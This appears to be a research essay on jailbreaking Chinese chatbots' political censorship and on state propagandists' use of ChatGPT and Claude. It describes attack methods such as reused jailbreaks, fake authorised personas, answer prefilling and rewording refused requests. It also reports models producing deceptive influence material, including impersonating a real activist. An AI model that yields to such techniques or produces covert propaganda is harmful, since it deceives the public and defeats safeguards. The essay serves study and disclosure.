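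Under Chinese standards, however, companies should limit how often a user of these services can enter forbidden content, so a user who needs dozens of attempts to find a working prompt would soon reach the limit. A citizen with one account could lose it, while a foreign agency could spread its attempts over hundreds of accounts or test prompts on a downloaded copy of the model. The success rate against a filtered Chinese app is therefore probably well below 74.5% for an ordinary user and closer to that figure for a state. None of these studies measured this rate, so the estimate is an inference from how the filters behave.

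### Is the weakness political or general?

DeepSeek's political restrictions don't appear to give way much more easily than its safeguards against weapons and hacking. A large gap might mean that a Chinese company only pretends to censor, doing just enough to pass inspection. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), researchers at the AI safety group FAR.AI, asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro for help with cyberattacks, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The model refused every plain request, but three kinds of attack succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every subject area.

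None of the attacks took much skill. The easiest reused, unchanged, a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model. It took about 15 minutes and worked every time. Another, which invented a user with special authorisation, took about 45 minutes. The slowest took two and a half hours and inserted text at the start of the model's answer so that the model appeared to have already judged the request safe. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and programming. In the formula above, r was 1 and c was almost 1, so the refusals gave almost no protection against someone who knew one of these tricks. The team used DeepSeek's official API, so any filtering DeepSeek applied there also failed to stop the attacks.

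Other Chinese models have resisted hostile prompting better on subjects outside politics. In CAISI's jailbreak test, GLM-5.2 still refused most malicious hacking requests. It often gave less useful detail with the jailbreaks than without them, similar to the effect of the hostile persona in Cui's test. CAISI judged it more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it compared. However, the test used fixed prompts, and an adaptive search might have found more jailbreaks that worked.

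Without any jailbreak, GLM-5.2 also never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits but stated no malicious purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards likewise failed to stop it from attempting offensive hacking in tests that NIST published. A model with a low conditional attack success rate still has no protection on requests it accepts from the start.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the weakness is general, and the evidence mostly supports them. Some American models also lose most of their political refusals, and DeepSeek loses refusals about weapons as easily as refusals about politics. But the weakness varies by subject. Z.ai made GLM-5.2 fairly firm in refusing hacking requests, while Ozerov's prompts to its later GLM-5.3 Flash produced a plain statement that China violates human rights. Developers seem to get robustness in the subjects they work on, and several Chinese developers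 have so far not worked very hard on either political refusals or refusals about dangerous subjects such as weapons and hacking.

### Can a leaky barrier still control what people read?

Censors may not need robust refusals. Liu and colleagues draw on Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who argued in the 2018 book *Censored* that China's internet controls work largely through friction. Determined people can get around them, but the extra effort deters many others, who read something else instead. On this view, a model could still censor effectively even if a 64-step search overcame three-quarters of its refusals, because hardly anyone runs such a search.

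Friction probably works best when users don't notice it. Some people who see an open refusal will realize that something is being withheld and go looking for it, whereas a fluent stock answer gives them no reason to. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, followed one Chinese model family over three generations and found that its refusals on sensitive political questions fell from 25% to zero, while the slant of its answers rose to the highest level in the study. An AI judge scored the slant, so the scores are better for comparing models than as exact measurements. A conditional attack success rate in the strict sense can't be calculated for the newest generation, because there are no refusals to overcome. A test based on refusals would have wrongly indicated that the censorship had ended.

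But getting round a restriction takes less effort after the first time. Once one person discovers a jailbreak, others can copy it, as the recycled DeepSeek prompt shows. With an open-weight model, someone can also publish a version without the restriction. The American company Perplexity did this with R1 1776, a version of R1 that it retrained on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics. Naseh and colleagues ran their 10,030 prompts through it and found none of R1's censorship patterns. Anyone with access to that version can ask about those topics as easily as with any other chatbot.

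The friction argument is therefore strongest for the ordinary user of a domestic app, who asks once, gets a bland reply and moves on. It barely applies to a foreign ministry, research laboratory or intelligence service, which can pay someone to keep trying. None of these studies measured how many ordinary users give up, and Roberts was writing about websites and search engines, so it is still unclear how far the argument applies to chatbots.

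Restrictions that hinder people without stopping them all are also far more useful to a censor than to someone guarding against weapons. A government that wants to shape public opinion succeeds if most people see the approved account, even if a few thousand find another. A safeguard against biological weapons can fail completely when one capable person gets through. A censor may therefore tolerate a 75% success rate for hostile prompts that would alarm a safety team.

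### Do safety and censorship share their defences?

Many researchers are trying to make refusals harder to break, almost always with weapons, crime or hijacked software in mind. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that this work also improves censors' tools. Alignment methods, the techniques developers use to make a model follow chosen values, work the same way whatever those values are. Preference training rewards the answers its designers prefer, and a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, blocks whatever its examples label as forbidden. A classifier improved to catch disguised questions about explosives could, with different examples, catch disguised questions about Tiananmen.

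*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an influential early paper on preference training, acknowledged a "very legitimate concern" that the technique could be used for censorship, fraud and misinformation. Chinese companies have since adopted the same methods for political purposes. Naseh and colleagues found that ten training examples in which the answer was a fixed refusal were enough to make a small model censor 98.5% of new questions about Taiwan.

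A developer can clearly apply a safety method to political subjects if it wants to. Evidence from examining models' internals is mixed on whether hardening a model's safety refusals automatically hardens its censorship too.

A model represents a text internally as a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. They can find a direction that separates two kinds of request by comparing the average position of each. Frank measured one direction for politically sensitive questions and another for harmful requests, then calculated the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The cosine was about 0.05 in models from three developers and 0.93 in a model from a fourth. Strengthening one kind of refusal could therefore easily strengthen the other in the fourth developer's model,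 but would be much less likely to do so in the rest. All of these models were small, and larger ones may be organised differently.

Researchers have removed political refusals from a larger model without removing its other refusals. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) compared the internal states of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model when it refused political questions and when it answered ordinary ones. They then shifted those states away from refusal while the model was writing. The political refusals almost disappeared, but the model still refused a standard set of harmful requests, and its general abilities hardly suffered. The method requires control of the running model, so it is not hostile prompting, but it shows that the two kinds of refusal can be separated in practice. The same technique can also make a model refuse chosen political subjects it would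 otherwise discuss, which is an example of what Ball and Hackemann fear.

The best reply to Ball and Hackemann is that robust censorship is harder to build than robust safety, because it requires a model to contradict what it knows. Casademunt and colleagues showed Qwen models their own censored answers as though another model had written them, and asked whether the answers were accurate. The models spotted the falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored American model did. The researchers also trained the models on general examples of honesty unrelated to China. Over ten answers to each question, the share of known facts that the smaller model revealed rose from 26% to 73%. Honesty is a central aim of alignment research, so some of that research works against censorship. A company that wants its model to be truthful about everything except 12 political topics has to keep the rest of the training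 from weakening those exceptions.

This reply is convincing for political tuning but much less so for filters, because a separate program that deletes answers about Tiananmen works equally well whether or not the model knows what happened there. Safety work in China is also advancing on filters. Baptista and Chen reported in August 2026 that Z.ai had added systems to GLM-5.3 that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had also trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Z.ai describes these systems as protection against hacking, and nothing suggests that it built them for censorship, but it could reuse much of the same machinery with a different list of forbidden subjects. Critics told the two journalists that such safeguards become harder to enforce once the model's parameters are public, which would also be true of political filters.

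Ball and Hackemann consider an objection that a libertarian might raise, that developers should stop hardening models because jailbreaks act as "freedom insurance" in the way that VPNs let people past national firewalls. However, a general jailbreak also unlocks help with weapons and cyberattacks. Open-weight models allow a better approach, since R1 1776 and the work of García-Ferrero's team both show that someone can remove the political restrictions and leave the rest alone. People who can use only a closed domestic service do not have that choice, and for them the comparison with VPNs is fair.

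The opposite objection is that governments have simpler tools, such as bans. China already keeps Western chatbots out of its market, and a ban requires no advances in alignment. But a ban only removes the competition, and regulators still have to rely on developers to control what domestic chatbots say. Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop. They ask for independent tests of political bias and suppression, and for enough competition that users can choose between models with different restrictions.

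Competition would help most people outside China, who can already switch between Chinese, American and European models. It would do little for users in mainland China who can access only approved services. They have the most to lose from better filters, which would not affect a foreign government attacking its own downloaded copy of a model.

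## Who tries to get around another country's chatbot censorship, and why?

Outsiders have published several attempts to get past Chinese chatbots' political restrictions, for varied reasons. One group wanted strike advice for Chinese workers, a researcher wanted to check a safety test, and a security firm wanted to sell software. Other companies retrained Chinese models to use them in their own products. In the tests that governments have made public, they have mostly asked plain questions and graded the answers.

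### Advice for workers

Gazzetta's *DeepSeek's double life* describes a test by a group that works on getting useful information to people. The group gave DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Gemini five problems that a Chinese worker might face. Four were about basic rights in a Guangdong electronics factory, illegal overtime at Hangzhou technology companies, organising colleagues, and using WeChat to coordinate a delivery drivers' protest. The fifth was about the Jasic affair of 2018, when the authorities arrested workers who had tried to form an independent union in Shenzhen.

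When testers asked DeepSeek directly about strikes or independent unions, it would begin an answer, delete it and suggest another topic, which is how an output filter behaves. The testers took screenshots of the text before it disappeared and used them to reword their questions in blander terms. DeepSeek then gave detailed advice on finding allies, agreeing on demands, protecting representatives and preparing for failure. Without being asked, it also gave the addresses and phone numbers of local human resources departments in Hangzhou.

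The Western chatbots discussed the same subjects freely but were less useful. ChatGPT offered templates for petitions and complaints. It also recommended two labour organisations, but one had closed years earlier and the other worked from abroad. Gazzetta warns that a worker who tried to contact them could attract the authorities' attention. Gemini explained the Jasic affair well but kept telling workers to consult a labour lawyer, which most of them can't do.

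Gazzetta concludes that a censored Chinese chatbot may give a Chinese worker better practical advice than an uncensored Western one. That is plausible, but the evidence is limited to five scenarios, and the testers themselves judged which answers were useful. DeepSeek sometimes gave a different result when the testers repeated a question, and no wording they tried produced some of the information they wanted. A worker in the middle of a dispute usually doesn't have time to keep trying as the testers did, so the people who could most use the advice are the least likely to get it.

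### Exposing what a model will say

After Cisco reported that DeepSeek's R1 was easy to jailbreak, a researcher at Georgia Tech's Internet Governance Project set out to see whether someone with no programming skills could do it. Success would also count against the popular claim that R1 was a propaganda tool for Beijing.

In the first test, conducted in Korean on 25 January 2025, the researcher asked R1 whether Xi Jinping was an authoritarian dictator. R1 answered that Xi had concentrated power but that the Chinese people supported him. The researcher then asked gradually more sensitive questions about Hong Kong, Taiwan, the Communist Party's problems and Xinjiang before returning to Xi. This time R1 listed his constitutional changes, his political use of anti-corruption campaigns and his strict social controls, and added that people often saw his leadership as "dictatorial".

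The change is less impressive because the two questions differed. The early question asked whether Xi was a dictator, while the last one asked R1 to explain his dictatorial behaviour, which assumed the answer. The researcher does not report asking the last question in a fresh conversation, which would have separated the effect of the build-up from that of the wording. R1 also never refused in the exchanges described, so the researcher was shifting a slanted answer rather than overcoming a refusal.

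In the same week, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, published a test of DeepSeek and called the chatbot a disinformation machine for Beijing. The researcher found the contrast puzzling, but both results can be right, because a chatbot can give the official position in response to a plain question and criticise it after a long conversation. The response to the plain question matters more for judging a chatbot's effect on the public, because most users will see only that response.

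A critic who wants to expose a chatbot's bias may only need to ask it plain questions. RSF's *Controlling information in the age of AI* quotes replies from Chinese chatbots about RSF, a press-freedom organisation. Baidu's Ernie called it a "Western political instrument disguised as a defender of press freedom". Qwen gave RSF's 2024 ranking but added that the Chinese government guarantees freedom of expression.

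Some efforts to expose a foreign chatbot's censorship are also marketing. In *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, Webster tested DeepSeek's R1 for Promptfoo, an American firm whose software searches for jailbreaks. R1 gave a stock reply to about 85% of 1,360 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. Webster then ran Promptfoo's own attacks on R1 and speculated that DeepSeek had done the bare minimum to satisfy regulators. The post gives no success rate for the attacks.

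The 85% refusal rate is also easy to misread. One of the prompts asks how to get around media restrictions to broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei, and in tests by Naseh's team, an American model refused nearly as many prompts from what appears to be the same set.

### Retraining the model

A company that wants to build a product on a Chinese model has a stronger reason than curiosity to remove the model's political restrictions, because its customers will see the answers. The best-known attempt, Perplexity's R1 1776, passed the tests that Naseh's team ran. Other developers released "abliterated" copies of DeepSeek's models, which were edited to remove the refusals.

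*Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project study by Colville, Yang and colleagues, was less encouraging. The researchers tested models from ten companies, including original Chinese models and others built on them. They found official Chinese guidance in all ten companies' models, and none of the tested attempts to retrain or "decensor" a model had removed it completely.

These findings are compatible because the tests measured different things. Naseh's team checked whether R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer. Colville and colleagues also checked for what they call "soft propaganda", answers that play down criticism of China or dismiss it as biased. Removing refusals does little to prevent such answers. Casademunt and colleagues make a similar distinction, and expect abliteration to work very well on questions that a model always refuses.

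The effects of retraining can also disappear unexpectedly. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users, runs on a DeepSeek model that its developers adapted with DeepSeek's help. When testers asked it in English about the history of Taiwan as its own country, it gave a balanced answer, but when they added a stray apostrophe to the question, it replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. Colville and colleagues also cite research in which decensored models became censored again after quantization, a common way of shrinking a model by storing its parameters less precisely. A developer could therefore find no censorship when testing the full-sized version and then release a smaller version that is censored.

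Governments can end up funding models that still reflect another government's positions. Abeja, a Japanese company, received 100 million yen from Japan's economy ministry to develop AI models, and built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. In Japanese, its model listed allegations of abuses in Xinjiang alongside Beijing's denials. One reply described the model as developed by Alibaba Cloud and inclined to support the Chinese government's official position. Colville and colleagues put each question to a model only three times, so their study shows that such answers remain after adaptation, but not how often users encounter them.

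The choice of retraining data also matters. When Casademunt and colleagues trained Qwen models on ordinary chat examples unrelated to China, the models' answers became more truthful. When they used the same questions with answers written by DeepSeek, honesty fell. Generating training examples with a censored model is cheap and common, but it could restore some of the censorship that retraining was meant to remove.

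Some adaptations are not meant to make a model more open. According to Colville and colleagues, models that Indian companies built on DeepSeek refused to discuss Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. A model that a university in the United Arab Emirates built on Qwen refused to discuss Emirati abuses in prisons in Yemen.

### Governments as examiners

The US government has tested Chinese models' political answers more than once. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models and look for "malign foreign influence" from their use. In a comparison CAISI published in September 2025, three DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as four American models did. That ratio doesn't show how common such answers are, since it would be the same for rates of 2% and 8% as for 20% and 80%.

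The next published test, from CAISI in December 2025, was more informative. It rated five models in four languages by a "CCP alignment score", the average share of Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agree with. In Chinese, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 26%, about the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had expanded its list of questions since September, so these scores can't be compared with the earlier ones.

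CAISI's later reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 do not score political answers. The first, published in May 2026, covers capability and cost, and the second, published in July, adds hacking, hijacking and biology. The figures for Kimi K2 Thinking describe a model now more than a year old, and developers can change political tuning between releases.

Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models*, based on a government memo, reports that the State and Commerce Departments have also asked Chinese models a standard set of questions in Chinese and English. Asking in both languages is sensible, but a difference between the answers doesn't by itself show that a model was censored. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese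 than in English. Their developers had no Chinese regulator to satisfy, so the likely cause is the Chinese text the models were trained on, much of which had been censored. A fair test needs a non-Chinese model answering in the same language as a baseline, and CAISI's December comparison used GPT-5 for this.

Examiners who test a model only in English and Chinese may also miss problems that appear in other languages. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes an audit in which six models answered seven questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. DeepSeek was largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points.

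Testers also have to decide which version of a model to test. Colville and colleagues asked Kimi K2 Thinking the same questions as a downloadable model and on the company's international website. The downloadable version kept close to the Chinese government's position. The website, which could search the internet, gave balanced answers on religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy, and cited Human Rights Watch among others. On some other questions, it began to draw on foreign sources, then stopped and refused to answer. When users asked about preserving Uyghur culture, the website also consistently recommended a study tour of southern Xinjiang run by universities that the researchers link to official messaging, while the downloadable model recommended nothing. A developer deciding whether to build on Kimi needs results for the downloadable version, but a government worried about its own citizens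 needs results for the website.

Taiwan's top intelligence agency, the National Security Bureau, inspected the Chinese AI apps DeepSeek, Doubao, Baidu's Yiyan, Alibaba's Tongyi and Tencent's Yuanbao, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan warns of biases, data breach in Deepseek, other Chinese AI* (2025). The bureau worked with investigators from the justice ministry and the police, and split the inspection into application security and generated content, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

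The inspectors tested the apps' security against 15 indicators from an existing Taiwanese standard for mobile apps. Particle.news' *Taiwan’s NSB Flags Security Breaches, Pro-China Bias in Five China-Made AI Models* gives the bureau's results: Tongyi failed 11 indicators, Doubao and Yuanbao 10, Yiyan nine and DeepSeek eight. The faults included collecting screenshots and forcing users to accept unreasonable privacy terms. The bureau also found propaganda favouring the Communist Party, historical bias and disinformation in the content. The security results are easier to check, because another laboratory can run the same 15 checks on the same apps. A finding of historical bias depends much more on the questions and on who grades the answers, and Taiwan's government is a party to the dispute over its history.

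These assessments have a political use. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The Taipei Times reported that a Taiwanese deputy minister cited the bureau's work in parliament while confirming that government agencies could not use Chinese AI apps. Neither government is neutral, but that doesn't make its measurements wrong. The DeepSeek and Kimi models are available to anyone who wants to repeat the American tests.

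### Has any government run a jailbreaking campaign?

None of these assessments amounts to a government campaign to jailbreak a rival's domestic chatbot. In such a campaign, an agency might write prompts for Chinese citizens to use, or pay someone else to find and spread such prompts.

The nearest case comes from Sweden, where the Psychological Defence Agency, a government body, funded *Guided Intelligence*. The researchers tried well-known jailbreaks on several models, including DeepSeek's online chatbot, to see how well the safeguards held against requests for dangerous information such as recipes for explosives. Most people would call this publicly funded research, although by a strict reading it is a minor act between states, because a state paid for hostile prompting of a foreign company's live service. The researchers take sole responsibility for the study, they published the results,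 and no Chinese user got a different answer because of it.

A lack of public evidence would make a large campaign somewhat less likely, because prompts distributed to thousands of people would leave many copies, and the Chinese authorities would have good reason to publicise them. It would be almost no evidence against a small, secret effort. An agency working on a downloaded model leaves no trace with the developer, and a Chinese company that discovers successful attacks on its live service may not want to tell its regulator that its filters failed.

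An accusation from Beijing or Moscow would not by itself show that foreigners were behind the prompts. Governments that censor have an interest in blaming foreigners for what their own citizens do, so the accusation would need evidence of who wrote the prompts and who paid for them.

There is also a practical reason to doubt that such campaigns would be common. A foreign government that wants Chinese citizens to read about Tiananmen can give them an article. With a jailbreak, each reader would have to extract the same information from an app run by a company that answers to the Chinese state, and the result might be wrong.

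### What a jailbroken answer proves

A jailbroken answer depends on the prompt as well as the model's training. It may repeat something from the training data, but it may also be a plausible invention or a response to what the user suggested. People who jailbreak a censored chatbot often treat the forbidden answer as what the model "really" thinks. The Internet Governance Project, for example, titled its post *DeepSeek Says "Xi Jinping is a Dictator"*.

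One way to judge the answer is to compare two probabilities. Let X be the claim in the answer. The strength of the evidence that the model had learned X is

P(model states X | it had learned X) ÷ P(model states X | it had not learned X)

Suppose a leading question would make a model state X 90% of the time if it had learned X and 75% of the time if it hadn't. The ratio is 1.2, so the answer is weak evidence that the model learned X. Now suppose a neutral question gets a specific detail, such as a name or a date, 40% of the time from a model that had learned it and 1% of the time from a model that was guessing. The ratio is 40, so that answer is much stronger evidence. These numbers are invented to illustrate why a question that assumes Xi is a dictator reveals so little about R1, even if everything in R1's answer is true.

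Casademunt and colleagues properly tested whether withheld knowledge was recovered, because they had an answer key. They included a fact in the key only if it appeared in at least three of an American model's 20 answers to a question and a second American model confirmed it. They counted the fact as recovered only if a censored Qwen model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it over ten answers.

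By this measure, general honesty training nearly tripled the number of facts recovered from the smaller Qwen model. None of the training examples covered the censored topics, so the researchers conclude that the model already contained the facts. This is much stronger evidence than a single dramatic reply, since the questions didn't supply the facts and the result holds over hundreds of them.

The same study gives good reasons to distrust individual answers. With one of the best prompting methods, the model often mixed falsehoods into its reply as examples of a censored AI's answers, and a careless reader could quote one as a revelation. The answer key is also limited because it came from American models. It would miss any fact that only the Chinese model could supply, and it could include an error that both American models shared.

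Asking a model whether it has censored an answer is not a reliable way to find out. When asked whether an answer it had just given contained anything inaccurate or biased, the larger Qwen model was fairly reliable but raised more false alarms than when it judged the answer as another model's work. The smaller model reported problems more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. A chatbot's statement that it has been censoring therefore shouldn't be taken at face value, and neither should the Abeja model's explanation for siding with Beijing.

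A journalist with one jailbroken answer doesn't have ten samples to compare or an answer key to check it against. The journalist can check claims about well-documented events, such as the Tiananmen killings, in other sources, but then the chatbot has added little. If the answer claims to reveal a secret that no public source records, the journalist can't tell a leak from a confident invention. The answer can still show that a restriction failed, which is what a security tester wants to know.

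### The risk to users in China

A foreign researcher who sets off a Chinese chatbot's filters risks losing an account, but a user in mainland China could be risking more, because the account can often be traced to a real name. Ablove and colleagues found, when choosing services to study, that Chinese chatbots commonly require users to enter a code sent to a mobile phone. Many accept numbers from only a few countries, or from mainland China alone, where each number is tied to an identity card.

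The services also record information about what people ask. Ablove and colleagues found channels for monitoring usage in all five chatbots they examined. Doubao's traffic included a numerical risk label, which had one of four values in every blocked chat. Baidu-Chat attached safety warnings to some chats. Qwen tagged questions by subject, even those it didn't block, using tags such as "Politics", "Censorship" and "Freedom of Information". A company could use such labels to identify politically sensitive questions and then look up the phone numbers of the people who asked them. The traffic doesn't show whether any company does this or passes the results to the police.

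Surveillance of chatbot users would have a precedent in TOM-Skype, the main version of Skype in China. Ablove and colleagues cite a 2011 study that found surveillance of its users' conversations as well as keyword filtering. Gazzetta warns that users' attempts to get around DeepSeek's censorship probably generate similar records, "potentially marking them for surveillance", but gives no example of this happening to anyone.

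A jailbreak probably exposes a user to more risk than a plain question. Someone who asks once about a strike could be curious or careless, but ten increasingly disguised versions of the question show that the person knew the subject was forbidden. Under the Chinese standards, the company should also act against an account that repeatedly submits forbidden inputs. A prompt copied from a foreign website may be riskier still, because the company can find it there too and search its logs for the wording.

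Foreign activists who publish jailbreaks for Chinese readers leave those readers with most of the risk. Running a downloaded model requires no account or phone number and keeps prompts out of the company's logs. But it does require a suitable computer and some technical skill, and the factory workers in Gazzetta's scenarios are unlikely to have either.

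## Do state propagandists need jailbreaks to use foreign models?

State propagandists usually don't need jailbreaks to use foreign models. Propagandists working for or in support of governments have used the American chatbots ChatGPT and Claude to write comments, translate articles and edit reports, and in most published cases the models did the work. Getting an account was harder. OpenAI bars access from China and Russia, and Anthropic blocks it from Iran, so users there had to hide their location. A few operators also reworded requests that a model had refused, and hackers have invented cover stories to get help. Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their own products, and it has some large gaps.

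### A refused plan

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised China's human rights record in Inner Mongolia and who became prime minister soon afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the user proposed six tactics. One was to send Japanese politicians complaints about Takaichi from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents. Another was to stir up anger about American tariffs to distract from Japan's relations with China.

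ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The report covered five themes from the original draft, so the user had worked out most of the plan before asking for advice on it.

OpenAI linked the account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user regularly asked ChatGPT to edit reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Communist Party. Investigators could check some of what the reports described. For example, one report mentioned a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", which published dissidents' personal details. The name matched the logo of a site OpenAI had already linked to Spamouflage, a long-running network of fake accounts that Meta attributed in 2023 to people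 associated with Chinese law enforcement.

The campaign against Takaichi reached almost nobody. Investigators found its hashtag on X, the art site Pixiv and a few blogs, mostly on posts with no engagement. One YouTube channel used the hashtag, but none of its videos had more than four views by late November. The user reported that the platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

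ChatGPT's refusal neither stopped the campaign nor led to a jailbreak. The user's reports describe hundreds of staff and experiments with local copies of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm those claims, but if they are even roughly true, the refusal barely hindered the campaign.

### Requests that look like office work

Most requests in the published cases were much less revealing. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one group of accounts that probably belonged to a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. Its staff asked ChatGPT for short comments and comic strips claiming that AI data centres were raising electricity bills for ordinary Americans. Fake accounts then posted them on X alongside links to real news stories. ChatGPT refused only when the same staff asked for personal attacks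 on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li.

The complaint about electricity prices was deceptive because a Chinese contractor posted it in the name of an American who didn't exist. Thousands of real Americans complain about the same thing, so a model has little reason to refuse a single request for such a comment. The developer, however, can look at everything an account does over several weeks and notice a pattern.

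Much of the other work was office administration. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one, which the company calls "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines" respectively. The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and fabricated material was a minority of the work, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They also appear to have controlled a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center, whose local staff did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published was the staff's own research.

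OpenAI did not tie the Russian operation to a particular agency. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, notes that the operators asked about Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. That suggests a connection, but they could also have been researching a competitor.

The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and used ChatGPT to help pitch and polish their articles. One of them, "Ervin B. Hoskins", warned readers of a small Florida newspaper about the consequences of war with Iran (Mina, 2026, *Iran's Borrowed Faces*). OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a company for hire but could not identify the company or its client, so the link to the Iranian state is unproven.

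Three other Iranian cases have much firmer links to the state. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) ties one account to the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, part of the culture ministry. It ties a second to a propaganda office that ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad, and a third to a director-level official at the Bina Cultural Observatory. The users had Claude write campaign plans, operating manuals, invented personas and lists of people to target. One set of documents contained plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral. Anthropic mentions no refusals in these cases.

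Four accounts serving Russian state media used Claude largely for ordinary newsroom work. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova turned Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles, some of which appeared on the state news agency RIA Novosti. The former editor also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the country's September 2025 election. A contractor wrote Spanish articles for Sputnik's Latin American readers, and an employee of a state broadcaster produced captions and voiceover scripts for live television. Anthropic has high confidence that the output went to Russian state media, partly because it found matching text in published posts.

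### Hiding from the company and confiding in the model

The Iranian users got access to Claude by connecting through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and registering with foreign phone numbers. They then repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution employed them and what their jobs were. Some of the documents they worked on carried their institution's branding.

Someone using a jailbreak would normally do the reverse, using an ordinary account and lying to the model about who was asking and why. These users evidently didn't expect the model to refuse if they told it the truth, and from what Anthropic reports, they were right. Their honesty with the model is the strongest evidence that influence work seldom needs a jailbreak.

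The Chinese and Russian operators also used VPNs. Using a VPN breaks a company's rule about who may have an account, but it isn't hostile prompting because it doesn't change what the model reads. The same is true of rotating between accounts. One man in Bangladesh used 29 accounts this way while producing fake news in support of the Awami League, which lost power there in 2024.

Operators also tried to deceive their readers. A Russian user who wrote about African politics under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin" sometimes asked ChatGPT to leave out em-dashes, since many people take them as a sign of AI writing. Others told Claude to remove any mention that a story came from state media. These instructions help an operation avoid exposure, but they don't overcome a model's refusal.

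### Open requests for deception

Innocent-looking requests, a common explanation for the lack of jailbreaks in influence operations, are only part of the reason. The models also carried out requests that made the deception fairly obvious.

A user in Kenya asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets and told it to make them look like spontaneous public opinion. Anthropic found no government involvement in that case, but it linked another account, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. In hundreds of sessions, that user gave Claude the same file describing "a coordinated transatlantic and regional operation to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally". The user also had Claude write testimony for two supposedly independent speakers at the UN Human Rights Council and told it not to mention the UAE in either speech. In the second Chinese group that OpenAI banned in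 June 2026, one user called the accounts it ran a "water army", a common Chinese term for paid commenters, and asked for material that would benefit China.

Innocent wording can't explain these cases. The developers probably trained their models less thoroughly to refuse political deception than to refuse help with weapons. A model that refused every request for text in another person's voice would also annoy many legitimate customers, including advertisers, novelists and campaign staff.

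The largest opposition case is harder to classify as a jailbreak or an ordinary request. Anthropic linked a network of users to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, because at least four of them worked for the media outlets of its political wing. The users had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, told it in Persian that it was now that person, and used it to hold live conversations with his contacts. Giving a model a persona is a standard jailbreak technique, and this persona was a jailbreak if Claude would have refused a plain request to impersonate the activist. But Anthropic reports no earlier refusal, and impersonation was what the users wanted Claude to do, so they may only have been describing the task. The MEK is not a state, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that a government was directing it.

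### Operators who did work round a refusal

The clearest counterexample is a platform for manipulating elections, aimed mainly at Malaysia. Anthropic traced it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The operator used Claude to build software that ran about a thousand fake accounts on X, sorted voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies by race and religion, and rewrote articles for a fake news site. It also produced dossiers of false allegations against an opposition politician.

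Claude refused some of this work, wholly or in part. It identified one dossier as material for political defamation, and it objected to wording that openly suggested a psychological operation. The operator then, in Anthropic's words, "negotiated sanitized wording to keep building toward the same capability". If Claude did what it had earlier refused to do, the rewording was a simple jailbreak. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the refused work the operator eventually got.

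It is also unclear whether any state was involved. One request was for a million artificial views on the account of Malaysia's sitting prime minister, and the operator pursued a contract with the country's communications regulator. Anthropic found no evidence that the operator won it, and doesn't name a client.

A Russian operation in the Central African Republic has a stronger link to a state and a more mixed result. A Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to run the daily output of a radio station the Wagner Group had created. Anthropic concluded that this person was the local media coordinator for Politology, which it describes as an influence branch now under Russia's foreign intelligence service. Researchers who track Wagner supplied the tip and independently confirmed who was involved.

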